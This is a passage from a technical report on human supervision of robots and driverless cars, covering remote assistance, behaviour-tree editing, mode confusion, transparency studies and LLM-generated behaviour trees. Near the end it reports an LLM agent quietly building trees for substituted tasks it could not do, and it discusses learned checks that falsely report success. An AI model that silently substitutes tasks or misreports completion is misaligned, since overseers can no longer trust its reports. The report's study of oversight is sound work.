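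The result is encouraging for robots that get stuck, but the software learned to increase the area explored, not to prevent harm. A robot parked in front of a fire exit might ask for help because it had stopped exploring, but it would not take the exit into account. The learned rule is also harder for a supervisor to read than a fixed rule such as "less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds". For known hazards, fixed rules are probably still better, with learned requests for help as a supplement.

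### Remote assistance for driverless cars

Driverless taxis already depend on people who supply information and choose among options remotely. This raises the same questions about control whether or not the cars run on behaviour trees. Waymo (2026), the leading operator in the United States, had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one agent for every 43 vehicles. The fleet provided more than 400,000 rides a week, so agents had less than two minutes of working time per ride on average.

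Such a small staff can manage because, according to Particle News's summary of Waymo's letter to the US senator Ed Markey, agents give advice only when the driving software requests it and do not passively watch live video. The software resolves most requests before a person responds, and it can reject the advice it receives. Agents "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle", the company said in The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Only a US-based team that handles crashes and safety incidents could move a stopped vehicle.

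Network delay helps explain this division of labour. Waymo reported a typical one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds from its US centres and 250 from those abroad. If the picture and the reply each take 250 milliseconds, the delay is half a second, plus the person's reaction time. A car at 30 miles an hour travels 6.7 metres in that half second. Someone steering remotely would always be reacting to an old picture, whereas advice such as "the left lane is open" stays useful for longer and leaves the braking to the car.

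Direct control is more feasible at low speed. Waymo's incident team has a tool that can prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 miles an hour, or about 45 centimetres in half a second. TechYes (2026) reports that Tesla's remote staff occasionally drive vehicles at up to 10 miles an hour, or 2.2 metres in half a second. Tesla calls this a "last resort" that avoids the wait for someone to recover the car on site.

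| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the intervention | The car asks for advice | Not stated for direct control |
| What people may decide | What to advise, and whether to prompt a stopped car forward | Whether to drive the car out of a bad position |
| What the car still controls | Steering, braking and whether to take the advice | Less, while a person is driving |
| Top speed under the remote tool | 2 mph | 10 mph |

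Outsiders have little evidence about how well these arrangements work. In February 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) asked seven operators 14 questions, including how often people intervene. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that none of them disclosed this. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether 70 agents are mostly idle or barely keeping up. The operators also set their own limits on network delay.

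All seven companies claimed that their cars will ignore dangerous advice. This is the most important claim for safety, but Senator Markey's office says that a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo vehicle "casts doubt on this claim". If a car cannot reliably reject bad advice, an agent's mistake can cause a driving error, even though the agent never steers the car.

### Editing a plan or a tree

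Editing changes what the robot will do in future, whereas the other interventions deal with the current situation. In *SHRIMP*, Schroder, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied people who edited a robot's plan before it ran. Their system uses a language model to turn an instruction such as "clean up the table" into a plan for a two-armed robot, then shows the result in simulation. Thirty-five people each used three versions of the interface. The full version let them view the plan in detail, step through it and edit it. The reduced version showed only the main steps and didn't allow editing. The basic version hid the plan, so people could only reword their instruction.

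People rated their own control higher with the full version than with the basic version, which showed no plan (3.50 versus 3.15), and they also rated the robot as more transparent (4.77 versus 4.34). But their workload was higher with the full version than with the reduced version, which showed only the main steps (37.9 versus 29.9). The reduced version brought no significant gain over the basic one. How well people completed the tasks did not differ significantly between the three versions.

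The researchers conclude that people need both to see a plan and to interact with it. This goes slightly beyond the data, because the full and reduced versions did not differ significantly in control or transparency either. The reduced version also hid the detailed steps, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of editing from that of seeing those steps. The extra workload was significant only for the easiest task, clearing the table, where several people felt they didn't need the editing tools.

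Behaviour trees are harder for newcomers to write. Styrud, Iovino and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of an Assisted Programming Interface for Behavior Trees*, gave 60 people, mainly engineering or computing students and software developers, 15 minutes per task to build trees for a simulated robot. Each person used an editor with an AI assistant, one without it and one with part of the assistant missing. The assistant combined a planner, a language model and two methods that improve a tree by trial and error. On a scale where 0 is a tiny tree that fails at once and 100 is the best result anyone achieved, the mean scores were:

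| How the tree was made | Score |
|---|---|
| By a person, without the assistant | 30 |
| By a person, with an assistant that lacked the language model | 40 |
| By a person, with an assistant that lacked the planner | 43 |
| By the assistant alone, from a goal a person had set | 88 |
| By a person, with the full assistant | 91 |

People added about three points to what the assistant scored alone, a small but statistically significant gain. The assistant used GPT-4, now an old model, so people might add less to a current one. Some participants rejected a suggested tree that already solved the task, tried to do better by hand and failed to find any solution. The score measured success in one predictable simulation, along with the tree's size and the robot's energy use, but not whether people understood their final tree.

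Tools that work well for programmers can also fail with other users. In *Human-Robot Interaction System for Non-Expert Users to Create and Debug Robot Behaviors*, Tulathum (2023) tested breakpoints, which pause a tree at a chosen node so that someone can inspect it. The 14 participants had no programming experience and included office workers, students and a plumber. Only one of the seven people given breakpoints could use them. The groups with and without breakpoints did not differ significantly in the time or number of attempts they needed. People relied mostly on the simulation and on a live tree that coloured each node by its status. With such small groups, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit, but the interviews suggest that people did not understand what breakpoints were for.

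The level of the actions also matters. In *Evaluating Methods for End-User Creation of Robot Task Plans* (Paxton, Jonathan and colleagues, 2018), 35 people built behaviour trees for a robot arm. Everyone who could use high-level actions, such as picking up any part to the right of the robot, completed the first two tasks, but some of those who had only simpler actions did not.

In all these studies, people worked over minutes rather than seconds, and nobody edited a robot's behaviour during a real job. A supervisor who has half a minute to keep a fire exit clear should move the robot and edit the charging rule the next morning.

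### Why an edited model needs another check

A small edit can change behaviour far from where someone made it. Suppose a shift manager notices that the pick-and-place robot queues at an occupied charger, and adds a condition to its recharge branch:

```
Sequence (memory): recharge
|-- Condition: battery below 30%?
|-- Condition: charger free?        <- new
|-- Move to charger
`-- Charge until full
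```

The new line breaks the earlier rule that a robot with a low battery must reach the charger within 120 seconds, even though the line itself looks sensible. If the battery is at 29 per cent and another robot is charging, the whole branch fails. The robot then goes back to carrying objects, as it does when the route to the charger is blocked, until the charger is free or its battery is flat. The pick-and-place branch now runs in situations where it did not run before, although nobody has edited it.

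A model checker could find this run if its model of the surroundings allowed the charger to be occupied. If the old model assumed a free charger, the engineer would have to change that assumption as well as the tree. A simulation might miss the fault, since it tests one run at a time and the charger might be free in every run tested. One repair is to have the robot wait near the charger, with an action that returns "running" instead of failing. Someone who knows the warehouse then has to confirm that the waiting place doesn't block anything.

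People also make mistakes with the order and type of nodes. One of Tulathum's tasks was to repair a tree with two wrong control nodes and two branches in the wrong order. Four of the 14 participants failed, although they knew the tree was faulty and could run it in a simulator. A supervisor who has just edited a tree has less reason to suspect a fault than the participants did.

Edits made through a language model need an even wider check. Six participants in Schroder and colleagues' study reported that similar instructions had produced different plans, so rewording one step could change others. Styrud and colleagues' editor lets people lock nodes that the assistant must not change or remove. This protects the node but not its priority, because the assistant can still add nodes around it. If the assistant put a new branch to the left of a locked recharge branch, and the new branch kept returning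 "running", the robot would never recharge.

After editing a behaviour tree, engineers should check the whole tree against every existing property, not just the ones that mention the changed branch. They also need to update the runtime monitors, the stored explanations and the supervisor's copy of the tree. Otherwise, a night supervisor may read the old charging rule, expect the robot to wait for the charger and wonder why it has gone back to work with a low battery.

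## Designing an interface a supervisor can use

Even an accurate, up-to-date screen can lead supervisors to make wrong predictions if it leaves something out or shows two different situations the same way.

### Observing, predicting and directing

Saghafian and colleagues name three requirements for overseeing an autonomous system. It should be observable, so that people can see what it is doing, predictable, so that they can tell what it will do next, and directable, so that they can change what it does. For the warehouse robot on its way to aisle 4, a screen could meet the requirements like this:

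| Requirement | The supervisor's question | What the screen shows |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | What is the robot doing, and how old is this information? | Driving to the charger with a full pallet, battery at 18 per cent, updated 1 second ago |
| Predictability | What will it do next, and what could change that? | The route through aisle 4, and a note that the robot stops within two metres of a person |
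| Directability | What can I do, and how soon will it work? | "Stop" and "Move to loading dock", each with the time it takes to have an effect |

The behaviour model supplies only part of the information a supervisor needs. The route has to come from the driving skill, and the delay before a command takes effect from measurements of the network and the brakes. An interface that shows only the behaviour model will probably do well on observability and poorly on the rest.

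*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) describes directability as letting operators change a system's assumptions and guide its problem-solving, which requires more than a stop button. For example, the supervisor could mark aisle 4 as closed and let the robot plan another route, although the European machinery regulation may not allow a remote supervisor to do that.

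These requirements make a useful checklist, but little evidence supports them as a set. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed experiments published up to January 2021, and its final selection included none on the design model built around these three requirements.

### Searching for mode confusion

Mode confusion is a person's mistaken belief about which mode a machine is in, and so about what it will do. Heymann and Degani developed a way to look for it using state machines. *A Bisimulation-Based Approach to the Analysis of Human-Computer Interaction* (Combéfis and Pecheur, 2009) builds on their work and defines properties that a model checker can test.

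The analyst writes two state machines. One describes everything the machine does, and the other describes the user's understanding of it, which normally has fewer states. The analyst also sorts the machine's events into commands that the user gives, observations that the user notices but doesn't control, and internal events that the user can't notice. Software then runs the two state machines side by side with the same commands and observations. Each step produces a pair (m, u), where m is the machine's state and u is the state the user believes it is in. Every pair that the search can reach must meet two conditions:

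- C(m) = C(u). The commands the user believes are available are exactly those that are.
- O(m) ⊆ O(u). The user's understanding allows for every observation the machine can produce.

If all pairs pass, the user's understanding gives "full control" of the machine. The condition on observations applies in only one direction, because a user who allows for an event that never happens can still operate the machine correctly. A separate check requires m and u to belong to the same mode.

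Combéfis and Pecheur illustrate this with the gearbox of a large vehicle, which has three levels (low, medium and high) and eight internal states. If the driver pushes the lever up in the low level, the gearbox goes to medium from first or second gear, but to high from third. A driver who thinks only in terms of the three levels can't predict which will happen. The smallest mental model that gives full control has five states, because the driver has to tell the three low gears apart but can ignore the gears within medium and high.

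The pick-and-place robot could have a similar problem. Suppose it waits when the place station is occupied and continues as soon as the station is free. The supervisor has one button that holds or releases the robot.

| Robot's mode | Screen | If the supervisor presses the button | If the station becomes free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | "Moving" | Changes to Held | – |
| Waiting | "Stopped" | Changes to Held | Changes to Working |
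| Held | "Stopped" | Changes to Working | Stays in Held |

A new supervisor could reasonably conclude from the screen that the robot has two modes and that the button switches between them. The supervisor also knows that a moving robot sometimes stops by itself. The search soon finds two problems:

| Event | Robot's mode | Supervisor's belief | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Working | Moving | Passes |
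| A box occupies the station | Waiting | Stopped | Fails: the robot can start by itself, which the supervisor doesn't expect |
| The supervisor then presses the button | Held | Moving | Fails: the modes differ |

The failure that occurs while the robot is waiting is dangerous. The supervisor sees "Stopped", assumes the robot will stay still until someone presses the button, and asks a colleague to lift the box off the station. Once the box is gone, the robot extends its arm.

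The designer repairs the interface by replacing "Stopped" with two labels, "Waiting: restarts when the station is free" and "Held: stays until you release it". Separate Hold and Release buttons replace the single button, so pressing Hold twice cannot start the robot. A supervisor who understands the three labels now has a model with three states. The search reaches only pairs in which the state in the supervisor's model matches the robot's actual state, and in each pair the supervisor expects the right response.

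Training supervisors without changing the screen would also pass the check. A supervisor who knew about all three modes could work out the current one from past events. The robot is waiting if it stopped by itself, and held if somebody pressed the button. But this fails for a supervisor who missed an event because they were doing paperwork or had just come on shift. Combéfis and Pecheur leave users with imperfect memory to future work. Until methods cover such users, designers can apply a stricter rule, which is that two modes should look different on the screen if they respond differently to the same button or event.

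Researchers have since applied the method to larger systems. In *State Event Models for the Formal Analysis of Human-Machine Interactions*, Combéfis, Giannakopoulou and Pecheur apply it to a realistic model of an autopilot, and they later added the analysis to an interface design tool. The method can show that a certain understanding of a machine is good enough, but designers still need to test whether people get that understanding from the screen.

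### Transparency levels

A correct mode label doesn't show why a robot is taking an action or what the action will probably lead to. Chen and colleagues' model, situation awareness-based agent transparency, sorts the information an interface can show into three levels. These levels resemble Endsley's levels of situation awareness, but they describe what is on the screen instead of what the person knows.

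| Level | Information | Example for the warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goals and proposed actions | Driving to the charger with a full pallet |
| 2 | Reasons and constraints | Battery at 18 per cent, and charging has priority below 20 |
| 3 | Projected outcome, chance of success and uncertainty | Will probably stop for a person in aisle 4 in about 30 seconds, if that person stays there |

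An interface doesn't always need all three. Chen and colleagues suggest that when time is short, the proposed action and the projected outcome may be enough. This would have suited the supervisor in aisle 4 that night, who had half a minute and needed to know where the robot would stop more than why it had turned.

A behaviour tree's active node provides level 1 information, and its conditions provide much of level 2. The tree provides less of level 3, which depends on the route, the surroundings and the skills. Displays based on trees are therefore likely to be weakest on the information that a hurried supervisor needs most.

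The behaviour model is meant to make people's trust match the system's reliability, so a good display of an unreliable robot should lower their trust in it.

### What experiments on transparency have found

The best results come from tasks where software proposes a plan and a person accepts or rejects it. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, an agent recommended plans for uncrewed vehicles and was wrong in three of every eight missions. People performed better when the interface showed more of the three levels, and their workload and response time did not increase.

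*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports a similar experiment with 131 students. Each made 200 choices between two vehicles, with up to 25 seconds per choice, using software whose advice was right 75 per cent of the time. In half the missions, the screen also showed how the software made its calculations and how conditions such as rain would affect each plan. With this information, participants used the advice more accurately, made correct decisions faster and reported a lower workload.

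Some participants also saw whether the software was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in its advice. Showing this had no overall benefit. When the software's confidence was low, people rejected more of both the wrong and the right advice. Level 3 of the transparency model includes uncertainty, but this result suggests a confidence label may not be a useful way to show it.

The paper also describes earlier experiments in which transparency made people more inclined to agree with the software. Their accuracy improved, but more because they accepted good advice than because they rejected bad advice. This helps oversight less, because oversight depends on catching bad advice.

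*Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* compared decisions made in 25 seconds with decisions made in 12. People were less accurate with 12 seconds. Transparency improved accuracy overall, but it didn't offset the effect of the shorter time.

Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments on transparency. Nine measured situation awareness and found either an improvement or no effect. Workload rose in only two experiments. The reviewers conclude that transparency is promising when people respond to proposals or supervise a system, but the participants in 12 of the experiments were not experts in the task.

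One of the exceptions involved licensed nuclear plant operators. When designers put information about automatic activity next to the components on the operators' usual displays, and added more detailed displays and messages, the operators responded faster to faults and reported a lower workload. In a later experiment, an agent ran the whole plant and separate displays showed its activities. These displays brought no clear benefit, and the operators detected fewer deviations in the plant. The experiments also differed in how much the automation did, so display position may not explain the different results. They are still a reason to put a robot's explanation on the floor map the supervisor already watches.

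In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi combined the results of ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average. But Chen, Barnes and colleagues, some of whom helped develop the three-level model, report that performance improved consistently in their own simulations. Both can be true, because a display that helps with one task may not help with another.

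The least favourable result comes from professional pilots handling several tasks. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested 24 US Army aviators in a simulation where software could take over some of their work. Displaying the software's state and reasons increased the aviators' workload, and they understood and predicted the situation better when the display left this information out. The researchers recommend showing it on demand or in selected phases of a flight.

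Vogl and colleagues tested only one design, and their aviators were flying, not watching a robot. But like the aviators, a supervisor with paperwork has to divide their attention, whereas the students had only one decision to make. Together, the experiments suggest that an interface should always show the current action, and show the reasons and projected outcome when the supervisor has a decision to make.

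### How much of the tree to show

Combéfis and Pecheur's software can help simplify a display by merging states that the user can treat as the same while keeping full control. It reduced a model of a home air conditioner from 154 states and 885 transitions to 27 states and 150 transitions. The user could ignore the fan speed but not the temperature setting, because the "up" and "down" buttons were unavailable at the ends of the range. If the buttons stayed available at the limits but had no effect there, the user could ignore the temperature too, so changing the controls can reduce what the display has to show.

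The method has a serious limitation for oversight. It merged the states in which the air conditioner was cooling with those in which it was idle, because the difference doesn't affect which buttons work. But someone checking for a fault needs to know whether the unit ever starts cooling. Supervisors have to detect faults as well as give commands, so a designer should start from the reduced model and add whatever distinguishes normal operation from likely failures.

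For the pick-and-place robot, four seconds after its battery drops below 30 per cent, the result might look like this:

```
SUMMARY
Driving to charger, holding an object
Why:   battery 29% (limit 30%)
Next:  charge until full, then drive to place station
[Hold]  [Take control]  [Show rule]

AFTER "SHOW RULE"
Selector                                    running
|-- Sequence (memory): recharge             running
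|   |-- Condition: battery below 30%?       success, 4 s ago
|   |-- Move to charger                     running
|   `-- Charge until full                   not reached
`-- Sequence (memory): pick and place       interrupted
    stored step: Move to place station
```

The expanded view includes the stored step because that step determines where the robot goes after charging. The view also shows when the tree last tested the condition, which Groot2's status data do not include.

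The display should expand a branch when the supervisor asks, and perhaps automatically when an action fails, when one branch interrupts another or when the robot needs an answer. It should not expand every active branch, because the picture would keep changing during normal work. People who used SHRIMP also reported a lower workload when they saw only a plan's main steps.

Live tree displays such as Groot2 suit developers, who can choose when to look, replay a run and search for the node they need to change. A supervisor may have only seconds, often can't change the tree and may not know what a selector is. Most of the non-programmers who tried breakpoints, a routine programming tool, in Tulathum's experiment could not use them. Both groups should see the same names for actions, so that a supervisor can report a problem with "Move to charger" and the developer can find it.

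### How many robots one person can watch

A supervisor's workload also depends on the number of robots. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time (IT) is how long the supervisor needs to deal with it. The largest number of robots one person can handle, called the fan-out, is roughly

fan-out = NT / IT + 1.

If each robot works for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, the fan-out is 9/1 + 1 = 10. While one robot works unattended, the supervisor has time to deal with nine others. If a better interface cuts the interaction time to 40 seconds, the fan-out rises to 14.5, so the supervisor can handle 14 robots.

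Interaction time has to include the time a supervisor needs to understand a robot's situation after switching from another robot. Adding the 27 seconds that drivers needed to recover from a secondary task would reduce the fan-out from 10 to 7.

The formula also assumes that robots need help at evenly spaced times. If the times vary randomly, several robots will sometimes need help at once. A standard queueing calculation, in which the supervisor handles one robot at a time, gives these average waits before a robot gets attention:

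| Robots | Average wait if each needs 60 seconds | Average wait if each needs 40 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 seconds | 13 seconds |
| 10 | 121 seconds | 45 seconds |

When a supervisor oversees ten robots, the number the formula allows, a robot that needs a minute of attention waits an average of two minutes to get it. Even with five robots, the average wait would have used up the half minute before the warehouse robot stopped in aisle 4. Fan-out is therefore an upper limit on how many robots one person can supervise when the work can wait. Where delays are dangerous, either the robots must be able to reach a safe state without help, or the supervisor must oversee far fewer of them.

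By the same formula, Waymo's ratio of about 43 vehicles to each remote assistance agent would require each car to run at least 42 times as long between requests as an agent takes to answer one.

### Eight tutors and an AI learning assistant

Most interface experiments last an hour or two, so they reveal little about oversight as a regular job. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months as they oversaw an AI assistant that helped 159 students with exercises. Besides their normal teaching, each tutor read at least five anonymised conversations a week and wrote comments on how the assistant should have behaved.

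The tutors found the workload manageable but the work repetitive. One called it "like a chore". They were also unsure whether their comments had any effect. For most of the study the comments had none, because the lecturer wanted to check their quality before changing the assistant. One tutor objected less to the time the task took than to spending it "for the wrong reasons".

In week 9, the researchers changed the interface and used the tutors' comments to revise the assistant's instructions. The changes had mixed success:

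| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Filter for choosing which conversations to review | Tutors valued the control and could pick more interesting conversations |
| Page for sharing conversations with other tutors | Created a sense of community |
| Feedback on the tutors' comments | Welcome, but too infrequent |
| One revision of the assistant based on the comments | Showed that comments could matter, but doubts about their effect remained |
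| Saving conversations for later | Little discussed, though one tutor used it to bring cases to colleagues |
| Messages to students | Allowed more direct intervention, but students couldn't reply |

The tutors also disagreed about what the assistant should do, and one noticed that they had judged similar cases in opposite ways. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can make such disagreements visible but can't settle them. Someone responsible for the system has to decide what counts as good behaviour. A warehouse has the same problem if nobody has decided whether a robot may wait in front of a fire exit for ten seconds.

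Several findings don't carry over to supervising a moving robot. The tutors reviewed conversations afterwards and could skip most of the 2,493 interactions, while a robot's supervisor has to handle urgent alerts as they arrive. The tutors also had the whole conversation in front of them, but a robot's log may omit the fire exit. Their comments didn't stop or redirect anything, so the study provides no evidence about takeovers. It also didn't measure how many of the assistant's errors the tutors missed. With eight tutors and about three weeks on the new interface, the study was too small and too short to establish how large or lasting the benefits were.

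The morning review of the robot's log is the closest match in the warehouse. It is also repetitive, and someone else later makes the changes it leads to. A supervisor who reports a bad rule should probably be told whether an engineer changed it. Live monitoring is more likely to be uneventful than repetitive, and a filter that makes reviewing more interesting will not help someone stay alert when nothing happens.

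### Testing an interface

To find out whether an interface helps people supervise, testers need to know when the robot is wrong. They can deliberately introduce faults, called seeded faults, into a simulation or controlled trial without telling participants when to expect them. For the warehouse robot, these could include a stuck battery gauge, an error in its position, and a stop in front of a fire exit while every rule is working. The test also needs harmless events that look odd, such as a sudden turn towards the charger. Without them, a supervisor who stopped the robot whenever something looked odd would get a perfect score.

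Chen and colleagues classify how people respond to correct and incorrect automation. Adapted to robots, their scheme gives five outcomes:

| | Supervisor does nothing | Supervisor takes the right action | Supervisor takes the wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot is working correctly | Correct restraint | – | Needless intervention |
| Robot has a fault | Missed fault | Successful intervention | Wrong remedy |

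Testers should count wrong remedies separately from missed faults. If a pallet is blocking an exit, a supervisor who notices it and presses "Stop" has detected the fault, but stopping the system doesn't clear the exit.

Missed faults and needless interventions also have to be read together. Suppose a test of two interfaces uses 20 faults and 80 harmless events, and produces these invented results:

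| | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Faults detected | 12 of 20 (60%) | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| Needless interventions | 4 of 80 (5%) | 20 of 80 (25%) |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.90 | 1.71 |

Sensitivity measures how well people tell faults from harmless events. It is d′ = z(detection rate) − z(needless intervention rate), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. People detect more faults with interface B, but they also intervene much more readily, and their sensitivity is no higher. A warehouse might still choose B if a missed fault could injure someone and a needless stop delays work by a minute.

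Testers should measure the time from the start of a fault until the correct action takes effect. Averaging this time over only the successful interventions can mislead, because an interface will seem fast if people miss all the difficult faults when using it. A better measure is the share of faults that people correct before a deadline, such as the 30 seconds in aisle 4, because every missed fault counts as a failure.

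The test should resemble the job, with real supervisors doing their usual other work and long periods without faults. Frequent faults keep people alert and make an interface look better than it is. But rare faults produce little data. If 20 supervisors each face one fault and all of them catch it, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Testers can combine long sessions, which measure whether supervisors notice faults, with shorter sessions full of faults, which measure how well they diagnose and respond to them.

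Satisfaction ratings are much easier to collect and can reveal that an interface is tiring or annoying, but they don't show whether people supervise well with it. In an experiment described by Van de Merwe and colleagues, transparency improved participants' answers to factual questions about the situation but not their ratings of their own situation awareness. Ratings can also fall for reasons other than a worse design. The tutors praised the new page for sharing conversations, yet all but one gave the task the same or a lower rating than before for connecting with other people. Faas and colleagues suggest that the page may have made them notice how little contact the task gave them.

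A test on the day of training also can't show what supervisors will remember. Testers should bring the same supervisors back after six or eight weeks without practice and give them new faults of the same kinds. If they detect faults as well as before but take twice as long to act correctly, they probably still recognise the problem but have forgotten the controls. Short, regular drills might then help more than another change to the screen.

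## Learned components inside a readable model

The warehouse robot's rule is to stop if a person is within two metres. A supervisor reads this as a person and a distance, but the robot has only camera images and, in most modern designs, a neural network that classifies them as "person" or "no person". If the network misses a colleague crouching behind a box, the condition returns failure and the robot drives on, even though it is running exactly the rule shown on the screen.

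Learned skills create the same gap between an action's name and what the action does. *CABTO* (2026) describes each action twice, by an action model with its intended preconditions and effects and by a control policy with its actual ones. For example, "Pick object" is intended to leave the object in the gripper, but with a learned grasp the object may end up on the floor.

A displayed model is fully faithful only if the software uses it to select actions, its conditions match the world, and its actions have their declared effects. Running the robot directly on a behaviour tree ensures only the first of these.

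Engineers combine learned and readable parts in three main ways:

| Arrangement | What people can read | What they can't read |
|---|---|---|
| A readable model calls neural-network skills | Which skill runs, and when | How the skill moves the robot |
| A language model writes the readable model | All the rules for choosing actions | Whether the rules match what the person wanted |
| Engineers extract a readable policy from a network and run that instead | The extracted rules | What the extraction lost |

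### A neural network in a leaf

Serbinowska and colleagues used BehaVerify to check a behaviour tree together with a neural network inside it. In their example, a drone flies to a series of goals on a 10-by-10 grid with 22 obstacles. The network replaces a conventional route-finding algorithm. It receives the coordinates of the drone and its goal as four whole numbers, then chooses to move the drone in one of four directions or not at all. The researchers trained two such networks, each with a layer of 1,000 neurons. One was right on 100 per cent of its training data and the other on 99.95 per cent.

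A thousand neurons would be hard for a model checker to handle, so BehaVerify replaces the network with a table. The network's four inputs each have ten possible values, which makes 10,000 combinations. BehaVerify runs the network once on each combination and records the chosen action in the table. The model checker then uses the table to search the drone's possible runs. The result is exact for that network, and the amount of computation depends on the number of input combinations instead of the number of neurons.

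The checker proved that both networks keep the drone out of the obstacles. It also proved that the network with 100 per cent accuracy always eventually brings the drone to its current goal, unless the goal lies on an obstacle. For the other network, the checker found a run in which the drone stops and never arrives.

One wrong row in the table is enough to strand the drone. If the network outputs "no move" at some square, the drone and the goal are in the same places at the next tick, so the network gets the same input and outputs "no move" again. Suppose the training data contained one example for every pair of free squares, or 78 × 78 = 6,084 examples. An accuracy of 99.95 per cent would then mean about three errors, and a test flight would reveal one only if it happened to reach that pair of squares. Nobody could have known from the accuracy figure that the errors would strand the drone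 but not crash it.

Tabulation does not work for camera images because there are too many possible inputs. Even a 10-by-10 image made only of black and white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰. For a 256-by-256 colour image, the number of possible versions has more than 470,000 digits. Larger inputs would require BehaVerify to write the network's layers as equations instead, which it can do, but the experiment did not use this mode.

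Rules about camera images are also hard to specify formally. A checker cannot test "stop whenever the image shows a person" on pixels, because nobody has a formula that picks out every image containing a person. Engineers can instead have one network reduce the image to a few facts and a second choose an action from those facts. They can then tabulate the second network's action for each combination of facts, but any proof based on that table assumes that the first network got the facts right.

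### Limiting a skill from outside

When engineers can't prove that a skill is safe, they can still restrict when it runs and decide what counts as success. In *BT-Agent* (2026), a language model chooses among skills built as behaviour trees. On every tick, each physical skill rechecks whether someone has cancelled it, how long it has been running and whether its safety conditions hold. The language model cannot disable these checks through the arguments it passes to the skill.

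*SharedKV-BT* (2026) similarly restricts when a step counts as finished. A learned model picks the skill, but the tree moves on only when a separate evaluator confirms the result from the state of the underlying system, not when the model reports that it has finished. A simulator can supply that state directly, but a real robot has to infer it from sensors, often through another neural network.

A smoothie-making robot illustrates the difficulty. In *From Dialogue to Execution*, Suzuki, Hori and colleagues (2026) used a behaviour tree to control the order of steps, the number of fruits and the retries, while learned policies moved the robot's two arms. In ten trials per action, with fake fruit and an unpowered blender, the best policies switched the blender on and off every time and closed the lid seven times, but put a strawberry in the blender only three times.

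If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the probability of succeeding within three attempts is 1 − (1 − p)³. For a strawberry, this is 66 per cent. Multiplying the results for all the steps gave an estimate of 34 per cent for the whole smoothie, or 6 per cent if the customer wanted six strawberries. These estimates are rough because each action was tried only ten times. But because the tree lists every step, a supervisor could do the calculation before the robot starts and decide to add the strawberries by hand.

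The calculation also assumes that the robot knows when an attempt has failed. A vision-language model (a network that answers questions about images) checks this by comparing pictures taken before and after each action. Suzuki and colleagues point out that a false "failure" wastes at most the remaining retries, while nothing limits the consequences of a false "success". They did not measure how often either error occurs.

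Suppose the check wrongly passes one failed attempt in ten and never rejects a good one. Each attempt at a strawberry then has a 30 per cent chance of succeeding, a 7 per cent chance of failing unnoticed and a 63 per cent chance of leading to a retry or, after the third attempt, a call for staff. Over three attempts:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Strawberry in the blender | 61% |
| No strawberry, but the tree records success | 14% |
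| The robot calls for staff | 25% |

Nearly one in five recorded successes would be false, and the supervisor's live display would show true and false ones in the same colour. The researchers recommend that the check return "failure" when it is uncertain. A scale under the blender would help more, because it would not depend on the same pictures.

### Behaviour models written by language models

When a language model writes a behaviour tree, people can read the tree before the robot runs it. The main safeguard is to limit what the model may write. In Salfity, Anderson and Pryor's *Contract-Grounded Behavior Tree Synthesis via Coding Agent* (2026), the robot's software gives a coding agent a list of skills with their parameters, the permitted control nodes and, in one version, templates for common patterns such as searching several places in turn. The software rejects any tree that uses anything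 else or has parameters of the wrong type, and returns an error message. The agent can then retry up to five times.

The researchers tried this on 110 simulated household tasks with Sonnet 4.6, a commercial model from Anthropic, and Gemma4:31b, a much smaller open model from Google:

| Language model | Templates | Valid tree at first attempt | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | No | 98% | 92% |
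| Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 100% | 96% |
| Gemma4:31b | No | 88% | 50% |
| Gemma4:31b | Yes | 90% | 83% |

The smaller model's results show that a valid tree can still fail. On 50 of the tasks, which varied the wording of instructions, Gemma without templates eventually produced a valid tree every time, but half of those trees failed. Fifteen broke down while running, and 10 ran to the end without achieving the goal.

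Salfity and colleagues also made ten requests that the robot had no skills for. The agent declined only five to seven of them, depending on the model and robot. In most other cases, it built a valid tree for a similar task. For example, when asked to call a lift, it built a tree for driving somewhere and waiting. A supervisor who read the tree would probably notice the substitution, but the study did not test this.

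Some systems also repair the tree while the robot is working. *BTGenBot-2* (Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci, 2026) trains a small language model to write trees from a fixed vocabulary of nodes and actions. If an action fails and the tree's own retries and fallbacks can't fix the problem, the model generates a new branch, and the software checks its format and vocabulary before inserting it. This repair step and the check before execution together raised the number of simulated tasks completed from 44 to 47 out of 52, or from 48 to 51 when the prompt included an example. Without an example, the robot completed 12 of the 16 hardest tasks whether or not they were used.

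After this kind of repair, a supervisor may be overseeing a different tree from the one somebody approved, and the success rate doesn't measure this problem. The vocabulary check doesn't test the new branch against any safety property. Engineers could limit automatic repairs to branches they have already checked, or have the robot stop and wait for approval.

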